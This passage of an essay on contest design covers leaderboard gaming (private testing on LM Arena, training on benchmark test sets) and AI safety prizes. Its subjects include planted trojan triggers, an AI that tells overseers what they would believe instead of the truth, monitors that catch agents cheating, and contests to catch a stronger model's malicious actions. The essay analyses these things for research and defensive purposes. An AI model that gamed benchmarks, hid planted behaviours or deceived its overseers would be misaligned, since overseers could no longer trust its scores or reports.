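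Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants published from 28 Kaggle contests between 2010 and 2021. They used an AI model to split each script into techniques and label each one. Extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names, as a clue to age and social status, counted as creative. Taking the logarithm of a variable or averaging several models with fixed weights counted as mechanistic.

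| Average number of techniques | Kaggle experts | Other contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 1.87 | 0.85 |
| Mechanistic | 15.95 | 12.92 |

Some of this gap arises because experts and others entered different contests. Within the same contest, experts used about 0.4 more creative techniques than other contestants and a similar number of mechanistic ones. They also scored 3.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Each creative technique was associated with a score about 0.9 points higher for non-experts and 1.3 points higher for experts, while each mechanistic technique was associated with a score only about 0.05 points higher.

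The labels are rough. A stronger AI model's labels matched only 63 percent of the first model's creative labels, and the researchers used the stronger model's label where the two differed. Only about 3 percent of entries came with public code, and Kaggle's expert status depends on how many votes a person's public code receives. The results fit the idea that creative work sets strong contestants apart. They can't show manipulation, because nobody observed the same people working without a contest. They also predate ChatGPT, so they don't test the claim that AI makes scores uninformative.

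### Steep prizes or weak ones

Qiu and colleagues also conclude that steeper prizes reduce manipulation, which seems to contradict Holmström and Milgrom. Steeper prizes lead all contestants to aim for a higher score. Once they have used up the easy mechanistic gains, raising the score further takes less effort through creative work than through more manipulation.

Both arguments can be right, as a variation on the earlier example shows. The team now has no customers who pay for quality, can work as long as it likes at a cost of $50 an hour, and runs out of ways to fit the test after 40 hours. If a point is worth $40, an hour of fitting earns $120 and an hour on a new method earns $40, so the team fits the test for 40 hours and then stops, because new methods would earn less than they cost. If a point is worth $60, an hour on a new method earns $60, so the team works on new methods too. The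 increase from $40 to $60, which ended all work on new methods in the first example, causes the team to start that work in this one.

Steep prizes can therefore help when good ideas raise the score, contestants quickly run out of tricks for raising it, and they have little other reason to innovate. Steep prizes do harm when the sponsor needs something the score doesn't measure at all, such as a model's honesty when nobody can check its answers. A larger prize never rewards work on that quality and may take time away from it.

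The result also gives only limited support to winner-take-all prizes. Qiu and colleagues count prizes as steeper only if no gap between neighbouring ranks shrinks, so if last place pays nothing, steeper prizes mean paying out more in total. Their theorem doesn't cover moving $50,000 from second prize to first, because that narrows the gap between second and third. Under steeper prizes, anyone who still does only mechanistic work does at least as much of it as before. The Kaggle data don't test any of this, because the researchers didn't compare contests with different prizes.

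Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, give a reason to avoid large gaps in value between ranks. In their model, developers start with models of different quality and can pay for extra training that raises a model's score but not its general quality. If overtaking the next model costs less than the higher place is worth, a developer will do it and others will respond, so no fixed set of training levels is stable. If overtaking always costs more than the higher place is worth, nobody does the extra training and the ranking matches the models' quality.

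For example, suppose five developers compete and moving up one place costs $15,000. With a single prize of $100,000, the developer in second place will pay to overtake the leader. With prizes of $40,000, $30,000, $20,000, $10,000 and nothing, moving up one place earns only $10,000 more, so no developer will pay to do it. The developers in Chen and colleagues' model can't do creative work, which is the main reason their advice differs from Qiu and colleagues'. The organiser of a public ranking can't easily follow either recommendation, because customers and investors decide what each place is worth.

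### Choosing what to enter

A developer can also climb a ranking by choosing its entry carefully. In April 2025 LM Arena ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta had released. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LM Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the released version to the ranking and changed its policy.

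Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a handful of companies could privately test several unreleased models on LM Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. The paper describes one company that tested 27 private versions before releasing a model that ranked second. Singh and colleagues also found that the site put proprietary models into more battles than open ones.

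LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't just report its best private result. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the share of open models in the ranking at 40.9 percent instead of the paper's 8.8 percent, because the paper had left out downloadable models such as Llama and Gemma. It also says the paper's estimate that private testing adds 100 points or more came from numbers unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The Decoder reports that LMArena denied that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage, but was considering a fairer way to choose which models voters see. Willison thought the reply missed the main point, that companies could test dozens of models, publish the best and hide the rest.

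Both sides are partly right, because testing many versions can raise a company's score in two ways. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each test has a standard error of 10 points. The top-scoring version will appear about 20 points better than it is. LM Arena's rule removes this advantage if the published score comes from new votes. But if voters like some versions more than others, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a company that can identify the favourite gains about 20 points that new votes won't remove. This is parallel search, and it's good product development if customers want what voters want, but a problem if voters reward something customers don't need, such as flattery.

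Even the choice of rivals can change a model's rank. The Bradley–Terry formula, like the lottery contest, assumes that the odds between two contestants don't depend on who else takes part. That assumption seems to fail for AI models, as it did for Corchón's football league. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) calculates that adding ten copies of whichever model most helps a given target typically raises the target by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to 4th. A company could therefore raise its main model's rank by entering others that lose to it unusually often.

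### Do rankings make models alike?

Users who can choose among several models benefit when the models are good at different things. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, show how a ranking by win rate can discourage this. In one of their examples, an existing model provides a value of 5 on each of two tasks, and a newcomer has 12 units of value to divide between them. Users usually pick the better model for a task, but make more mistakes when the two are close. Their formula gives:

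| Newcomer's value on the two tasks | Newcomer's win rate | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 |

The newcomer gets more votes as a second all-rounder, although a specialist would serve users much better, because a huge lead on one task wins hardly more votes than a comfortable one. Weaker newcomers have less reason to imitate. With 8 units instead of 12, a specialist wins 48 percent of the time and an all-rounder 27 percent.

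Donahue and Raghavan propose multiplying each win by the value of the winning answer. In the example, this gives the specialist 6.0 and the all-rounder 4.4. Voters would have to rate answers as well as compare them, and their ratings may be less reliable than their choices.

Raman and colleagues' model allows for either outcome. Developers with the same strengths tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise. The researchers then examined LM Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, using eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

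Models' overall scores moved much closer together between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. Developers also improved most in the categories where they had been furthest behind. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next leading model gained about 4.8 points more in that category.

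This didn't make the models interchangeable. After removing differences in overall strength, Raman and colleagues found that developers' profiles were about as similar as profiles shuffled at random. In every quarter of the data, Cohere did better in creative writing, and Anthropic did worse in English, than their overall strength would suggest. In total, 29 of 104 such differences never changed sign. The differences grew at first but have since shrunk.

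The data don't show that the ranking caused the convergence, since developers also learn from one another's research and serve many of the same customers. But the narrower gaps probably make the ranking harder to ignore. When the leading models are close, a few points can move a developer several places, which increases the incentive to tailor models to the measure.

### Training on the test

Many benchmarks combine scores on several datasets. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of these a developer would have to include in training to put its model at the top, assuming that training on a dataset makes the model the best on that dataset and changes nothing else. The table gives the median over all the models that might cheat:

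| How the benchmark combines the datasets | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13 | 16 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the datasets. It is harder to rig than average score because a perfect score on a dataset counts for no more than a narrow win. Suppose the leading model averages 60 percent and a weaker model averages 40 percent. By cheating to get perfect scores on a third of the datasets, the weaker model could match the leader's average score. If the leader beats 95 percent of its rivals on a typical dataset and the weaker model beats half, the weaker model would have to come first on nine-tenths of the datasets to match the leader's mean win rate.

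Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because BIG-Bench Hard's 24 datasets have about 17 million possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. Another weakness of mean win rate is that it depends on which other models are in the ranking. A company could change it by entering more models, which would not affect average scores.

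Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, trained French and English models that wrote well but did poorly on benchmarks. To see the effect, they then trained the models further on a mixture that included the benchmarks' test sets. This made the models' scores competitive but moderately reduced the quality of their writing. Even when test data made up three-quarters of the mixture, the models beat other open models only modestly. Cheating may therefore be less effective than Gordienko and colleagues assume.

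### Which remedies help

Replacing the test with a new hidden one removes the benefit of memorising the answers. In the first numerical example, if new questions cut the gain from an hour of fitting from 3 points to 1.5, the team keeps working on new methods until the value of a point reaches $200 rather than $50. But developers can train for the type of question. Meta customised a model to please LM Arena's voters, even though they write new requests all the time. New tests also cost money, and scores on different tests are hard to compare.

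Chen and colleagues recommend giving every model the same training on the benchmark's task before scoring it, so that earlier preparation makes little difference. They studied five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on a test that asks what a pronoun refers to. Without this common training, 18 extra training steps were enough for one model to overtake another. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, overtaking took at least 384,668 extra steps. They extrapolated the second figure from far fewer steps, so it is only a rough guide. An organiser also has to pay for the training and get access to the models, which companies with private models may refuse.

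The case for using several measures follows from Holmström and Milgrom's argument, because strong rewards do less harm when they cover more of what matters. Publishing separate rankings for coding, mathematics and writing, rather than one combined ranking, also gives specialists something to win.

Limits on submissions reduce the benefit of luck, but Baidu's 30 accounts show that the organiser has to know who is behind each entry. LM Arena could limit private tests or publish all their scores, so that readers could discount a model chosen as the best of 27. Even a ranking without private tests exaggerates the leader's score, because the leader is likely to have been lucky. Halving this exaggeration takes about four times as many test tasks, according to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which proposes a statistical correction instead. It also advises developers to claim a record only when their lead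 is larger than luck would explain.

Penalties for training on test data work only if organisers can detect it. If a developer gains $1 million by cheating and organisers catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed $9 million to deter it. Baidu left records on the organisers' server, but the leading AI companies keep their training data secret. Some developers also train on test questions by accident. Godey and colleagues found that the programs developers use to select high-quality web pages tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high ratings. Penalties are therefore better suited to breaches of the submission rules, where the organiser has the evidence and the developer can hardly claim not to have known.

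## Prizes for AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to make sure that AI systems do what people intend, including systems so capable that people can't check their work. Answers to many of their questions can't be scored, so a public ranking is of little use. Sponsors have offered prizes for safety research since 2017, partly to bring newcomers into a small field. The contests have drawn many entries, but the judges of several well-known ones found none that deserved the largest prize. Prizes seem better suited to problems with checkable answers, and AI agents now make progress on some of those problems very cheaply.

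### Prizes for ideas

The AI Alignment Prize of late 2017 planned to award $5,000 for essays on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that it drew more than 40 entries in two months and that they paid six winners $15,000 in total.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, ran a much larger contest in early 2022. Contestants had to propose a way to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows. In the centre's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but the people watching can't see anything wrong. Training the AI to answer honestly is difficult because training also rewards an AI that says whatever the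 people watching would believe, since the two kinds of answer agree whenever people can check.

The centre judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a story in which the proposed training produces a dishonest AI. An entry could win if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The centre offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

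This rule made the judging more predictable than in an ordinary essay contest, since contestants could look for counterexamples to their own ideas before submitting them. The centre also published the main strategies with counterexamples, which left a public record of approaches that fail. However, many winning entries were variations on the same few strategies, and nobody solved the problem. Even an entry that survived the judging could have been wrong, because the judges might not have thought of the right objection yet.

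AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, offered prizes for work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The other was corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down. The organisers offered up to $100,000 but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Newcomers could enter with a 500-word essay, which students would screen. The contest received 118 entries and awarded seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000.

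Some machine-learning researchers objected that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look suspicious to outsiders, however fair the decisions were. The organisers replied that hardly anyone else had thought much about AI safety problems. This limits the choice of judges in a young field, because outsiders can't easily tell a new idea from an old one, but judges from the same small circle may share blind spots.

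### A sponsor that went bankrupt

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The fund estimated a 15 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AI that could do any human job arrived by 2070. An analysis that moved this estimate to 7 or 35 percent would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 or above 75 percent would earn $1.5 million. The fund also offered similar prizes for changing its forecasts of when such AI would arrive.

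The fund itself would judge whether an entry had changed its mind, after spending tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that its views were roughly right. It therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to review a selection of entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld a large prize, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

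This was a thoughtful answer to the problem of stubborn judges, but it did not address the risk that the money would disappear. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, six weeks before the deadline, when contestants had already had seven weeks to work on their entries. The fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that payment now seemed very unlikely.

The fund had promised at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, or $195,000 in all. If it had deposited that much with a third party, contestants would probably still have had prizes to compete for, although a bankruptcy court can sometimes recover recent gifts.

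The thresholds also gave contestants a reason to exaggerate, as winner-take-all forecasting contests do. Someone who believed the risk was 25 percent could win $500,000 only by persuading the fund to raise its estimate to 35 percent. People who agreed with the fund could win $200,000, but only by writing the new standard reference on the subject.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder, later held its own AI Worldviews Contest and did pay. It gave first prizes of $50,000 to two essays, one arguing that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years and the other disputing an analogy between AI training and human evolution. Outside the contest, it also gave $75,000 to a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

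### Prizes for tests and planted triggers

A sponsor that can't describe a solution can instead pay for ways to measure one. In SafeBench, the Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 in prizes for benchmarks that assess AI safety: three of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The contest ran from March 2024 to February 2025. Entries had to distinguish safety from general ability, since otherwise a developer could raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. Winners normally had to publish their data, but the organisers would decide case by case for tests of dangerous abilities.

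Nearly 100 benchmarks competed, and four judges awarded all eight prizes. One $50,000 winner was AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in a web page or email can hijack an AI agent. Other researchers have used it widely, but the prize may have contributed little to this, because any benchmark released after the contest opened could enter, and AgentDojo's creators already had good reasons to publish.

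The Inverse Scaling Prize also offered $250,000, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Contestants in 2022 tested their tasks on public models, and the organisers then checked the trend on private models from several companies, much like a hidden test set. Reviewers also judged how important each task was. One winning task redefined familiar symbols. For example, it set π to 462 and asked for the first digit of π, and larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4.

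The Inverse Scaling Prize, which sought tasks on which larger language models do worse, awarded eleven prizes of $5,000 and withheld its larger ones. Google researchers soon tested a much bigger model on the eleven winning tasks and found that performance still got worse with size on only four. On six, it fell and then recovered. The contest had a precise score and found real weaknesses, but most of them were poorer evidence about future models than they had seemed.

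| Contest | Largest prize offered | Largest prize paid |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting hidden knowledge | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | $100,000 | $16,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Future Fund | $1.5 million | None |
| SafeBench | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Sponsors of the first three contests reserved their largest prizes for work they themselves judged exceptional, so an experienced contestant should treat such a maximum mostly as advertising.

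The safety contests whose results are easiest to check concern trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a particular input, called a trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge ran at a major machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. In the first year, contestants had to identify which of many neural networks contained trojans. In the second, they had to find the triggers planted in a language model. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best entries often found an input that produced the planted output, but scored only about 0.16 out of 1 at recovering the actual triggers, no better than guessing similar sentences. If the organisers had scored only whether an input produced the planted output, the problem would have looked nearly solved.

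Delaney's *AI safety prizes* describes a $50,000 prize that the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered for working out the hidden trigger in an AI model that anyone could download. The sponsors had planted the trigger, so everyone knew that a solution existed, which favours an open race in Halac and colleagues' model. Judging was also easy, because anyone could type a proposed trigger into the AI model and see what it did.

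Companies and nonprofit groups also run paid red-teaming contests, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave so that developers can fix the weaknesses.

### Paying for work already done

The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) splits its money about evenly between grants and retroactive prizes. Its manager, Max Harms, looks for good recent work, and researchers don't have to apply for a prize. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports prizes totaling $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, given to about two dozen researchers. The fund hopes to award more than $60,000 this December.

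A retroactive prize can't cause the work it rewards unless the researcher expected it, but it may encourage later work. Suppose a researcher thinks there's a 50% chance that the fund will still have money in a year, and a 20% chance of then winning $14,000, the amount Rubi Hudson received for a paper on corrigible goals. The expected value is $1,400, which is too little to live on but perhaps enough to persuade someone to work on this topic. Harms wants the prizes to become regular, predictable and large, though the fund doesn't guarantee that it will last.

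Harms makes the decisions alone, subject to approval by Lightcone Infrastructure, which houses the Corrigibility Research Fund. Harms excludes family, colleagues and, at this stage, the field's most famous thinkers. Work can still go unnoticed, and the fund admits that Harms missed Hudson's paper when it came out in 2025. In addition to the prize, which rewarded a completed result, the fund has since given Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant for future work.

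Martian, an AI company, used a similar mixture in its $1 million prize for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers could seek grants for promising ideas or awards for finished work, with an emphasis on models that write code.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, the largest of the grant programmes considered here. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available, or about £450,000 per project. The money comes from governments, charities and AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grantees can also get computing time and advice from the institute's researchers, which would be of little use after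 the work is finished.

Applications also take time. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical fellowship that pays one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, who each spend a day applying. Together they spend more working days than the fellowship funds. The Alignment Project looks much better by this measure. If a first application took 20 hours and a full proposal another 60, its applicants spent about 22,000 hours, or 11 working years. At £100,000 a year per researcher, its £27 million pays for 270 years of work.

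If the same 800 teams had each worked for 500 hours in the hope of winning one of 60 prizes, they would have done 200 working years of research in total, and 740 teams would have been paid nothing. Many would not have entered such a contest, including some that the grants now support. The projects range from economic models of AI behaviour to the mathematics of training, and it's hard to imagine a score that would rank them all.

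Small grants have problems too. The Corrigibility Research Fund received over 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million, and gave eight grants totalling $132,000. In the fund's *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms complains of applications evidently written by AI models and of applicants who cited the fund manager's theory without seeming to understand it. An AI model gave a second opinion on 93 applications and changed Harms's mind on about one in eight. This suggests that a single judge's first impression is not very reliable, though the model could see some of Harms's replies to applicants.

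A grant programme can also disappoint researchers, although they have less at stake. UK AISI had said that applications for another round of *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer, but by August its website said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Researchers who had been waiting lost some planning time, but not months of unpaid research.

### What would a billion dollars buy?

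In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group, looked into a very large alignment prize, of up to $1 billion. The study estimated how many hours of research it would attract, using the Clay Institute's Millennium Prizes for comparison:

1. People had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety since 2000.
2. A previous estimate put the time spent on one Millennium problem, P versus NP, at a million hours. Seven problems would make 7 million hours over about 20 years.
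3. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours.

The cost per hour then depends on the size of the prize:

| Outcome | Hours attracted | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize attracting the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling success | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| Success at the 95th percentile | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 |

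At $150 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 667,000 hours of researchers' time, nearly four times as many as the prize would attract in the middle case. On these figures, hiring researchers is a much better use of the money unless the prize does unusually well.

The calculation overstates the prize's expected cost, because a sponsor pays only if somebody wins. If there is a 10 percent chance of a winner, the expected cost of the $1 billion prize in the middling case falls from $5,700 an hour to $570, though the sponsor has to keep the money available in the meantime. A larger error, in the prize's favour, is to assume that the Clay prizes caused all 7 million hours of work. They can't have, because mathematicians worked on P versus NP long before anyone offered a million dollars for it.

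The study's author spent about 16 hours on it, had no other experience with prizes and asked readers to expect mistakes. The author thought less of the idea after a reviewer pointed out that the Millennium Prizes have a prestige among mathematicians that a new alignment prize would lack. The author thought that a prize 10 to 100 times smaller would probably be better, and that a badly chosen question could embarrass the field or encourage dangerous research. The greatest obstacle was that nobody had a question worth a billion dollars. The question would have to be hard, important and clear enough for outsiders to work on, and a winner would need a way to show they had answered it.

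### Delaney's case and the replies

Delaney's July 2026 essay is more favourable to prizes, but only for particular problems. Delaney thinks prizes are most promising for hardware that lets governments or companies verify how others use their AI chips. For example, a sponsor could promise to buy a set number of devices that restrict a data centre to running AI models rather than training them. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and thinks AI policy is a poor fit for prizes altogether.

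Some arguments for prizes are specific to the current wealth of AI investors. A philanthropist whose investments are growing quickly can promise a larger prize later instead of a smaller grant now. By the time the prize is due, AI systems may be able to help judge entries. A fund with independent judges might also let employees of AI companies pay for safety research without seeming to control it.

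A reader replied that the first argument works only if the sponsor earns higher returns than the contestants. If everyone can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth £1 million today to both contestant and sponsor. Most researchers can't earn such returns, so the sponsor may gain something. But researchers who have to borrow to pay rent will also discount a distant prize. Fast-growing fortunes can also collapse, as FTX's did. Delaney recommends holding the prize money in a vehicle with very little risk of bankruptcy.

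Another reader proposed judging each year's work once a year for the following ten years. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well in the year being judged. Covering ten years of work would take a hundred awards and cost $1 billion. Later juries would know much more about which work had mattered, but someone who did important work in 2027 might wait until 2037 for the last decision. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $10 million paid after ten years is worth $3.9 million at the start.

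Delaney also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name OscarD. One commenter, Austin, argued that prize enthusiasts overrate money and underrate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. Austin thought a popular blog's book-review contest had been very good at finding talent, while Open Philanthropy's large cash prizes for essays and criticism had been less impressive. Austin liked the idea of an annual award like the Nobel Prize, with prestige as the main reward. Chris Leong replied that money can help create the prestige. These are opinions, though the farm-machinery competitions, where medals mattered more than cash, support Austin's emphasis on prestige.

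### Five questions to ask of a safety problem

A prize suits a problem better when the sponsor can check success, the likely winner is unknown, and entrants can fund their own work. Its suitability also depends on how much harm contestants do by keeping their work secret, and on what someone who wanted the money but didn't care about safety would submit.

| Problem | Can the sponsor check success? | Is the winner unknown? | Can entrants pay their own way? | Does secrecy do harm? | A gamed entry |
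|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that verifies how people use AI chips | Mostly, by attacking a prototype | Yes | Companies can | Some | Resists the listed attacks but no others |
| Finding planted behaviour | Yes | Yes | Usually | Little | Detects traces of the planting |
| Supervising an untrusted AI system | Partly | Yes | If the rules limit computing | Some | Flags nearly everything |
| Explaining how a model works | Only narrow claims | Often | Often | A lot | Explains hand-picked examples |
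| Conceptual questions | No | Often | Only with spare time | A lot | Repeats the judges' own ideas |
| AI policy | Not for years | Seldom | Some institutes can | It varies | Sounds good and changes nothing |

The last column is probably the most useful for a sponsor, because it often suggests a better rule. Delaney proposes a contest in which entrants use a weak AI model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions. An entry that flags everything would catch them all, so the rules must also limit false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is malicious, even a supervisor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent raises about ten false alarms for each real one, and may be useless.

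Delaney warns that a prize for a particular approach to interpretability could look irrelevant within a year if researchers move on. When a field can change this quickly, short contests with renewable prizes make more sense than one large prize that stays open for a decade.

### Two possible designs

Suppose a sponsor has $200,000 and wants a program that detects whether someone has planted a hidden behaviour in a language model. The sponsor pays several independent groups to plant behaviours in half of a collection of models. Contestants practise on some of the models, then submit one program each. The sponsor runs every program on 40 models that no contestant has seen and awards $100,000 to the best program, provided it classifies at least 36 of them correctly.

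The number of models matters because AI agents can produce thousands of entries. With 20 models and a pass mark of 18, a program that guesses at random passes about once in 5,000 attempts, so 1,000 random entries have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one false winner. With 40 models and a pass mark of 36, a random guesser passes about once in 11 million attempts. A program that is right about each model 95 percent of the time passes the 40-model test in about 95 percent of attempts.

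Some of the hidden models should contain behaviours planted by methods missing from the practice set, so that a program can't win by recognising one group's technique. The other $100,000 reduces the contestants' risk. The top three could share $50,000 whatever their scores, another $30,000 could go to useful code published halfway through, and the remaining $20,000 could pay for computing time for teams that do well in an early round. A third party should hold the full $200,000 from the start.

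For a conceptual question, such as what it would mean for an AI system to welcome correction, the same sponsor has no test to run the entries on. It could start with eight grants of $10,000, drawn by lot from short proposals that meet a basic standard. It could then pay $20,000 for the best published objections to the resulting papers, which would keep the benefits of the 2022 hunt for counterexamples. Two years later, judges would divide the remaining $100,000 among the work that proved most useful, whether or not its authors had received grants. The judges would have to award all of it, as with Taylor's fixed prize.

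The delay makes flattering the judges less profitable, because by then other researchers will have tried to build on the work. The judges also need to be a mixed group. Suppose the best paper is one point better than the runner-up, and a typical judge's rating of a paper is off by two points. One judge picks the right paper 64 percent of the time, and five judges with unrelated errors pick it 79 percent of the time. If the five come from the same circle and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they pick it 68 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than one judge.

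Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, open until 1 May 2027, is for work on how AI systems treat one another and how they should. It offers a $20,000 first prize and follow-on funding.

### When machine effort is cheap

The case for prizes on measurable problems has become less obvious since a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results.

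For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one an agent's method closed. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, while one that closed half the gap on all three would score 50 percent. The researchers also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. A separate monitor read the code to catch cheating, and the agents never saw the final benchmark.

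In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the leading method beat the untrained model on the final benchmark for all ten alignment failures. The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, and the selected methods also worked on larger models. Improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so a prize for the best score on one test could easily reward a method that doesn't help elsewhere.

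For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

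Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers used to train the models. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour proposal.

A sponsor with a good set of benchmarks could therefore buy ten such runs for about $10,000. If it offered a $100,000 prize instead, contestants would have reason to spend nearly $100,000 between them running the same agents, and they would duplicate much of the work. In Wright's analysis, a prize is useful when researchers know the costs and the sponsor doesn't. The price of an agent's time is public, so on this kind of problem the sponsor can decide for itself how much to buy.

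Prizes could still pay for the human work that the agents depended on. People had to choose the failures, validate the benchmarks and keep one of them hidden, and SafeBench rewarded this sort of work. Sponsors could also pay for demonstrations that an apparently successful method fails in realistic use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment that shows why this would be valuable. Anthropic asked agents to find better ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one, and compared their results with those of two of its researchers, who had worked on the problem for seven days. The agents did better, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

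When solving a problem takes little effort, sponsors can also receive claims on prizes they had half forgotten. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who found sign errors in a set of online notes. FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* reports that an AI agent claimed the money in September 2026. A sponsor that leaves a safety prize with checkable solutions open for years should expect similar claims, and should set the amount by what a solution is worth, since the effort needed to find one may fall to almost nothing.
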